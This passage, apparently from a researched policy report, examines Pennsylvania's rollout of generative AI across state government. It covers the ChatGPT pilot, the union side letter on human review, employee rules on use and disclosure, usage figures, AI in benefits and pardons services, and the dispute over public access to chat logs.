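For a person who works 37.5 hours a week, this ranges from under 3% to 21% of working time. Even the 21% figure is accurate only if the participants guessed correctly.

In New York State's trial of a tool named AI Pro, participants' confidence in using generative AI rose by 36%, according to Public Personnel Law (2026), a blog on public employment, and users felt that they could often spend more time on complex work. The trial doesn't provide a firmer benchmark, because confidence is an even weaker measure of output than an estimate of minutes. People can become more confident with a tool without getting more done.

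### The case for the pilot

The pilot could have been worthwhile even if the true saving was far below 95 minutes. If an hour of an employee's time costs the state $50 (a round number for illustration), the state would recover the $617 it spent on each participant after that person saved only about twelve hours over the whole pilot. This estimate leaves out the time employees spent on training and surveys, and it assumes they used the saved hours well.

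The Center for Democracy and Technology also liked the pilot. *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026) quotes the Center's analyst Dwyer, who hoped other governments and companies would copy this kind of research instead of buying AI "with no clear goal or measurements in mind". Dwyer's colleague Quinn Anex-Ries added that an organisation should find a tool's inaccuracies before giving it to every employee, because wrong information may already be circulating by the time everyone has it.

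This seems right. For a fairly small sum, OA learned that ChatGPT was unreliable for case law, that beginners needed simpler training, and that cautious employees wanted clearer rules about data. Learning this after giving the tool to thousands of people would have been worse. Dwyer's description of the research as "documented value" overstates the evidence, at least for the time savings.

### How the union came to negotiate

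When the state announced the pilot, Steve Catanese, president of Service Employees International Union (SEIU) Local 668, worried that the new technology would soon threaten his members' jobs. The local represents nearly 25,000 workers. About 10,000 of them work for the state, in social services and benefits, and the rest include local government and private-sector employees.

Catanese asked state officials for job protections. To his pleasant surprise, they agreed to talk, and discussions over the winter led to a deal. The administration went further than the executive order by negotiating binding terms, since the order only required the Board to let labour organisations submit their views.

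The union had outside help from Michelle Miller, of a labour research centre at Harvard Law School, and Cynthia Conti-Cook, of Resistance Labs. Other unions may also need such help. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* examines this deal alongside agreements in Ireland and Italy, and finds that labour leaders in all three cases relied on allied unions or academic experts for technical support.

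### The governor's promises and the binding terms

The negotiations produced two documents with different legal weight. Shapiro's public letter of March 21, 2025 lists eight commitments to state employees. A side letter, a binding agreement that supplements a union's main contract, covers only the state workers Local 668 represents.

In the public letter, Shapiro promised to include union-covered employees in future pilots and to create a Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group. According to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025), he wrote that the administration would adopt the tools to improve efficiency and productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI". Because this promise concerns only motive, an agency could introduce AI to speed up its work, leave posts vacant a year later to save money, and argue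 that it had kept the promise. Shapiro made a stronger but non-contractual statement at the press event, saying that AI "will never replace our workers".

The side letter requires a "human in the loop", meaning that employees must "oversee, review, and guide" what generative AI produces, with the aim of accuracy, fairness and compliance with workplace standards. Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), in *Bargaining Victory*, describe this as human involvement at every step, not only a check at the end. They list several other terms:

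- A public worker is a person, and generative AI is a tool.
- The state must guard against discriminatory effects on protected groups and monitor for them.
- The agreement has no end date, so it can continue after Shapiro leaves office.

Catanese considered the definition of a public employee particularly important. It should make it hard for the state to treat software as a public employee, or to count one AI system's check of another as human review. The definition alone would not prevent the state from reducing its workforce, because a department could have a person review every output and still need fewer people than before.

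The side letter's main advantage over the executive order and the governor's letter is that the union can enforce it. Employees cannot sue under the order, and a later governor could drop the promises in Shapiro's letter. But the side letter covers only about one in eight of the nearly 80,000 employees under the governor's jurisdiction. The others must rely on the governor's promises unless their own unions negotiate something similar. Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections* recommends that unions seek broad terms and use one agreement as a model for others. Catanese said in 2026 that he knew of no other state government that had agreed to such protections with a union, and that he did not think the protections were guaranteed forever.

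The Collaboration Group consists of employees from Local 668 and managers from the Department of Human Services, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. They meet regularly, and in 2025 they discussed how AI could help caseworkers. The state then used their suggestions to change COMPASS, its online benefits system, in order to process applications faster and reduce errors in food assistance. Miller and Conti-Cook describe the group as a worker board that will "oversee" the introduction of AI, but the state describes a group that evaluates uses and gives feedback. The state's description doesn't suggest that the group can block a tool. The group does include frontline employees, who have no seat on the Governing Board.

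### Can reviewers catch the errors?

The side letter's main safeguard depends on people noticing when AI is wrong. Sharma questioned whether they receive enough training to spot "subtle or nonobvious errors", and noted that the effort of careful review may cancel out some of the tool's efficiency.

State employees must review and verify what generative AI produces, and must complete a course on responsible use before they get access. These requirements make it clear who is responsible for a mistake, but they don't show how many mistakes trained employees catch.

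The pilot can't settle this either, because participants could report only the errors they noticed. A lawyer can catch an invented court case by searching for it, but a caseworker would have to reread the original document to notice that a summary omitted one exception to a benefit rule. Participants reported that their most helpful uses required minimal review, which may mean that the output was good or that they did not check it carefully. OA could find out by planting errors in practice documents and counting how many its trained employees catch.

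## Employee rules and wider use of AI tools, 2025 to 2026

The Office of Administration (OA) had a general AI policy before Shapiro signed his order. OA's policy list dates it to August 29, 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A second policy, on public generative AI tools, is dated September 21, 2023, the day after the signing. Public tools are those open to anyone, such as the free version of ChatGPT. OA had presumably drafted the second policy before the governor's announcement.

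### What employees may and may not do

The August 2025 version of the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy allows employees to use only approved tools. The state's web page on AI lists ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot as approved for general use, and OA considers other tools case by case.

Employees may not enter personally identifying, confidential or nonpublic information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This protects residents, but it also keeps employees from using AI for much of the work they might want help with. A benefits caseworker can ask for a clearer template letter but can't paste in a client's file and ask for a summary. Catanese, the union president, said some members hope AI will lighten their workload, but that the benefits aren't yet clear, partly because of the limits on data. The ban can't cover every AI system the state runs, since the Department of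 Human Services uses AI to scan documents that benefit applicants upload.

The policy lets employees use generative AI to draft material, but a person competent in the subject must review it before publication. Requiring that competence makes sense after a pilot in which ChatGPT invented court cases. Cole Gessner of Carnegie Mellon's Block Center told Hakas that users should treat generative AI like a summer intern and double-check its work.

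The policy also prohibits employees from letting generative AI make decisions for them. This rule is hard to enforce because an employee who asks ChatGPT to rank three options and always picks the first has still formally made each decision.

The policy adds requirements for audits and human checks for consequential decisions that involve AI. These could matter more to residents than the rules on chatbots, because they could cover the scoring software that the order largely leaves out. The policy also limits non-text output, but OA keeps its detailed guidelines on non-text output, transcription, translation and coding on a site that only employees can open.

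### When employees must disclose AI

Employees must disclose when generative AI produced any part of a document. The notice must be prominent and name the AI system and its version, according to the text quoted in WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

A chat log that the public broadcaster WITF obtained shows how the administration interprets this rule. A state employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on land use from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and then asked whether the proposal had succeeded in other states. ChatGPT described reforms such as allowing more multi-family housing and requiring fewer parking spaces. Shapiro's Housing Action Plan later criticised restrictive zoning and parking mandates in similar language, though housing advocates have long made the same points.

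The administration replied that the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making" or determine the plan's content, so the plan needed no disclosure. But under the quoted rule, disclosure depends on whether AI generated any of the content, not on whether it influenced a decision. The plan may well have needed no disclosure under either test, since summarising one article is very different from drafting a state plan. However, an employee who considers only influence could leave the notice off a document that a chatbot partly wrote.

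### How the policy fits the order

The state's AI web page calls the 2023 order the "foundation" of its AI governance, but the policy cites a 2016 executive order as its authority. A later governor could therefore rescind the 2023 order without removing that authority. The policy also relies on "existing governance bodies", so an employee who reads it may not know whether to go to the Governing Board, OA's technology office or the agency's own managers.

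The policy is stricter than the order in some respects. It extends disclosure beyond public-facing services to documents that AI helped write. It also has an outright ban on letting generative AI make decisions, which the order lacks.

The order's accuracy value suggests testing the tool itself, but for everyday drafting the policy relies on employees to check each piece of output. Even if every employee does this, an agency may not know how often its chatbot is wrong unless someone collects the errors they find.

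### Training before access

The order requires OA to train employees who use generative AI, and OA decided to require the training before giving them access to the tools. The main course comes from InnovateUS, which Pennsylvania helps govern and which provides free online training for public employees. OA reached an agreement with InnovateUS in December 2024. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Announces Agreement with InnovateUS to Train Commonwealth Employees* describes self-paced lessons, with practical exercises, on writing prompts, using AI responsibly and reducing its risks.

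OA spokesperson Dan Egan told Government Technology that employees' familiarity with AI varied widely, so the training had to "cast a broad net" (*Pennsylvania to Roll Out GenAI Tools Across State Workforce*). Employees can take more specialised courses afterwards. In early 2026, the state also helped InnovateUS launch The Prompting Lab, a weekly practice session that may suit the beginners who struggled during the pilot.

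OA went beyond the order by adding generative AI to the annual security training that all employees take, including those without access to the state's AI tools. The December 2024 announcement presents the InnovateUS agreement as fulfilling Shapiro's promise of training for every employee and certification for those who want it, but none of the courses it describes includes certification.

### How many employees use the tools

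The administration has released figures at several points, though it has not always counted the same thing.

| Date | Users or trained employees | Others enrolled in training | ChatGPT Enterprise users and annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 1,500 had completed training | 4,100 | Not given |
| February 2026 | About 2,500 users | Not given | About 300, for $90,000 |
| April 2026 | Over 3,000 users in 35 agencies | 6,500 | Not given |
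| August 2026 | Over 3,000 users | 6,000 | 721, for about $216,000 |

The October figures come from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Strengthens Pennsylvania’s National Leadership*, the February figures from WPSU, and the August figures from The Philadelphia Inquirer.

In April, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania announced that over 3,000 employees used generative AI "in their daily work". In the state's timeline, however, over 3,000 is the number who had completed the training required before they could start. As the pilot showed, some people who finish a course rarely open the tool, so the number of daily users is probably lower than 3,000.

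The users are a small part of the workforce. PennWatch's *Employees* (2026), a page on the state's spending transparency website, counts 81,887 salaried and wage employees under the governor's jurisdiction on October 15, 2026. Three thousand users are about 3.7% of that total, and the 721 people with ChatGPT Enterprise are about 0.9%. If everyone who was in training in August gained access, the share would rise to about 11%. The share among office staff must be higher, since the total includes prison officers, state troopers and road crews. The tools have reached a larger share of agencies than of employees. PennWatch lists 36 agencies, so the 35 with users would be nearly all of them if the administration counts agencies the same way.

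ChatGPT Enterprise costs the state $25 per user each month. Most other employees use tools such as Copilot, which comes with the state's general Microsoft licence at no extra charge. A large expansion therefore adds little in licence fees, but employees also spend time on training and checking output.

No more than about a quarter of current users have the product OA tested in its pilot. Copilot may save more or less time than ChatGPT did, and it may make different mistakes. The April 2026 announcement repeats the pilot's estimate of 95 minutes a day but gives no new estimate for the larger group.

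### AI in public services

The order's duties on bias and disclosure probably don't apply to the best-documented AI systems that residents deal with, because those systems are probably not generative AI.

The Department of Human Services has used AI to check uploaded documents since October 2025. People who apply for or renew benefits through COMPASS must upload documents to verify their information. The software alerts them if an image is blurred or of poor quality, or if a document seems irrelevant. Mélanie Terrasse, who leads user research at the state's digital service, told Nihill that applicants for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, get this warning before they submit, so they can send a more legible copy.

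By April 2026 the software had scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 30% of them, or roughly 120,000. If most of the flags were right, this would have saved caseworkers a lot of deciphering and spared applicants some delays. But the announcement does not include what share of the flags were correct, how many applicants sent a better copy, or how processing times changed.

Terrasse said the state began with its lowest-risk uses, and this seems to be one of them. An applicant whose document is wrongly flagged might lose a few minutes and have to take a second photograph. The state says the software informs people of "potential issues", which suggests that they can still submit the document. The harm would be greater if some applicants gave up after a wrong warning, or if the software flagged documents in other languages more often. The order probably doesn't require Human Services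 to test for this, because the software sorts images and creates no new content.

The Department of Labor & Industry rebuilt two chatbots in June 2025, one for workers who claim unemployment benefits and one for employers who pay unemployment taxes. The AI identifies what a person is asking, even if the wording is unusual, and matches the question to an answer that staff have already approved. If no approved answer fits, the chatbot passes the person to a live representative. These chatbots don't write their own answers, so they fall outside the order's definition of generative AI.

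This design prevents the chatbot from inventing a benefit rule, though it can still pick the wrong approved answer. The department reports that the chatbot now handles about 65% more customers without human help. That is encouraging, but the announcement gives no starting number, and the increase may only mean that more people used the chatbot. The count might also include customers who received a wrong answer and left.

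The Board of Pardons uses AI to copy handwritten clemency applications into its online tracking system. Staff used to retype them, Lieutenant Governor Austin Davis told Spotlight PA (2025). The change came with a wider project that put the application online and added a form in Spanish. The time saved could matter a lot to the board, which has only 17 employees, according to PennWatch.

Whether the order covers this transcription depends on the software. Older handwriting recognition identifies letters and words on the page. A newer language model can instead generate likely text, and may fill an illegible gap with a plausible date or offence. The language model would be more likely to count as generative AI under the order, and its errors would be harder to notice. In either case, a staff member should compare the typed version with the original, because a mistake could affect how the board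 sees an applicant's past.

In February 2025, Pennsylvania's human resources staff used generative AI to match the state's most urgent vacancies with similar federal jobs, so that the state could recruit people who had left the federal government. Employees could check the suggested matches before approaching anyone.

The state plans to add more document processing and customer service chatbots, and OA is exploring AI for writing code and modernising old software. If future chatbots generate their own answers, the order's requirements on accuracy, bias and disclosure will apply to them in full.

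### Guidance on hiring

In March 2026 the Office of Administration issued guidance for state hiring managers and job applicants on generative AI. The order covers agencies, so the administration went beyond it by adding rules for applicants.

Applicants may use generative AI to research an agency, practise interview questions and edit their materials. They may not use it to misrepresent their qualifications or answer questions during a live interview, and they may record or transcribe an interview only if everyone consents. An applicant who breaks the rules may lose the job opportunity and face administrative or criminal action, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Guidance for Generative AI Tools & Job Seekers*. The rules do not apply to accommodation tools such as screen readers.

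The line between editing and writing is unclear. The full guidance permits "editing support", while a shorter summary, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Use of Generative AI in the Hiring Process*, bars applicants from presenting AI-generated content as their own. Both allow an applicant to have a chatbot fix the grammar in a résumé, but an applicant who asks it to turn accurate notes into a cover letter might comply with the full guidance and still break the rule in the summary.

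Hiring managers may not use generative AI to make hiring decisions. The guidance allows its use for drafting and summarising, and OA has held workshops for recruiters on writing job postings with AI. If managers may also use it to summarise applications, it could still influence hiring decisions. For example, a candidate could miss out on an interview because a summary left out their most relevant job.

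### What the public can see of the Board's work

The Governing Board first met in October 2023, according to the state's timeline. The order requires monthly meetings, so the Board should have met about 38 times by the end of November 2026. The administration has prominently credited the Board with only one specific recommendation, the ChatGPT pilot, which Shapiro announced three months after the first meeting.

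As of early December 2026, the state's AI web page lists the offices that sit on the Board but has no agendas, minutes, decisions or bias test results, and no list of the state's AI uses. A wider web search also found no Board agendas or minutes. Their absence doesn't violate the order, but residents can't tell how many requests the Board has reviewed, whether it has ever advised against one, or whether it has kept to its monthly schedule.

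Chat logs could have provided another check on the use of AI. In 2025 WITF requested employees' ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen agencies. The governor's office refused, arguing that the logs were personal working papers and records of internal deliberation before a decision. In February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals of such refusals, largely agreed.

The ruling doesn't exempt every chat. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the Pennsylvania NewsMedia Association, told WPSU that chats are "presumptively public" until an agency proves an exemption, and that a policy or press release written with AI remains a public record. Employees may use generative AI only for drafts, which makes its use safer. But the governor's office treated the requested chats as drafting and research, so the same rule could keep most chats private.

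In Washington State, the public radio station KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from local governments and found that many documents written with AI lacked the clear label that state guidelines called for. Reporters needed the logs to discover this, because an unlabelled AI document looks like any other.

The head of Common Cause Pennsylvania, which campaigns for open government, said it was unclear whether the Shapiro administration follows its own disclosure policy. OA could address this concern by comparing a sample of chats with the resulting documents and publishing the share of those documents that carried the required notice. The chats themselves could stay private, which would protect employees' reasonable interest in asking a chatbot basic questions without their questions appearing in the news.

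### Critics of agency use

Cole von Glahn, a technology policy analyst at the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, told Hakas in 2025 that generative AI was still "much more experimental" than the older kinds of AI governments have used for years. He saw possible benefits but was not convinced they outweighed the risks. He was more open to AI in permit processing, where every applicant fills in the same boxes and staff follow set rules. State Representative Jason Ortitay wanted to try AI permit processing at one environmental protection office before any wider use.

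Egan replied for the administration that it wanted to give employees AI tools that help them work better, that training would come first, and that generative AI was no replacement for employees' knowledge and experience. A spokesperson for Human Services, which was still considering AI, pointed to the state's policies and oversight. These replies explain how the state tries to limit the risks, but they don't show that the benefits outweigh them, which was von Glahn's point.

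Sharma, the law professor who questioned the pilot, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that as the tools improve, a government short of money may be tempted to spend less on staff. State officials stress that AI has made government more efficient without eliminating jobs. That may be true so far, but under 4% of the workforce uses the tools, so it is too early to expect a visible effect on total employment.

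Mark Fagan, who lectures at Harvard's Kennedy School and has written a book on how governments can use AI, is more optimistic about the technology. He thinks governments should start with a specific problem and use AI only if it is the best solution. The document checker fits this approach well, since unreadable uploads were already delaying applications. General chatbot licences are harder to justify on those grounds, because the state gives employees a tool and leaves many of them to find their own uses for it. Fagan argued that counting those employees won't show whether the tools create value.
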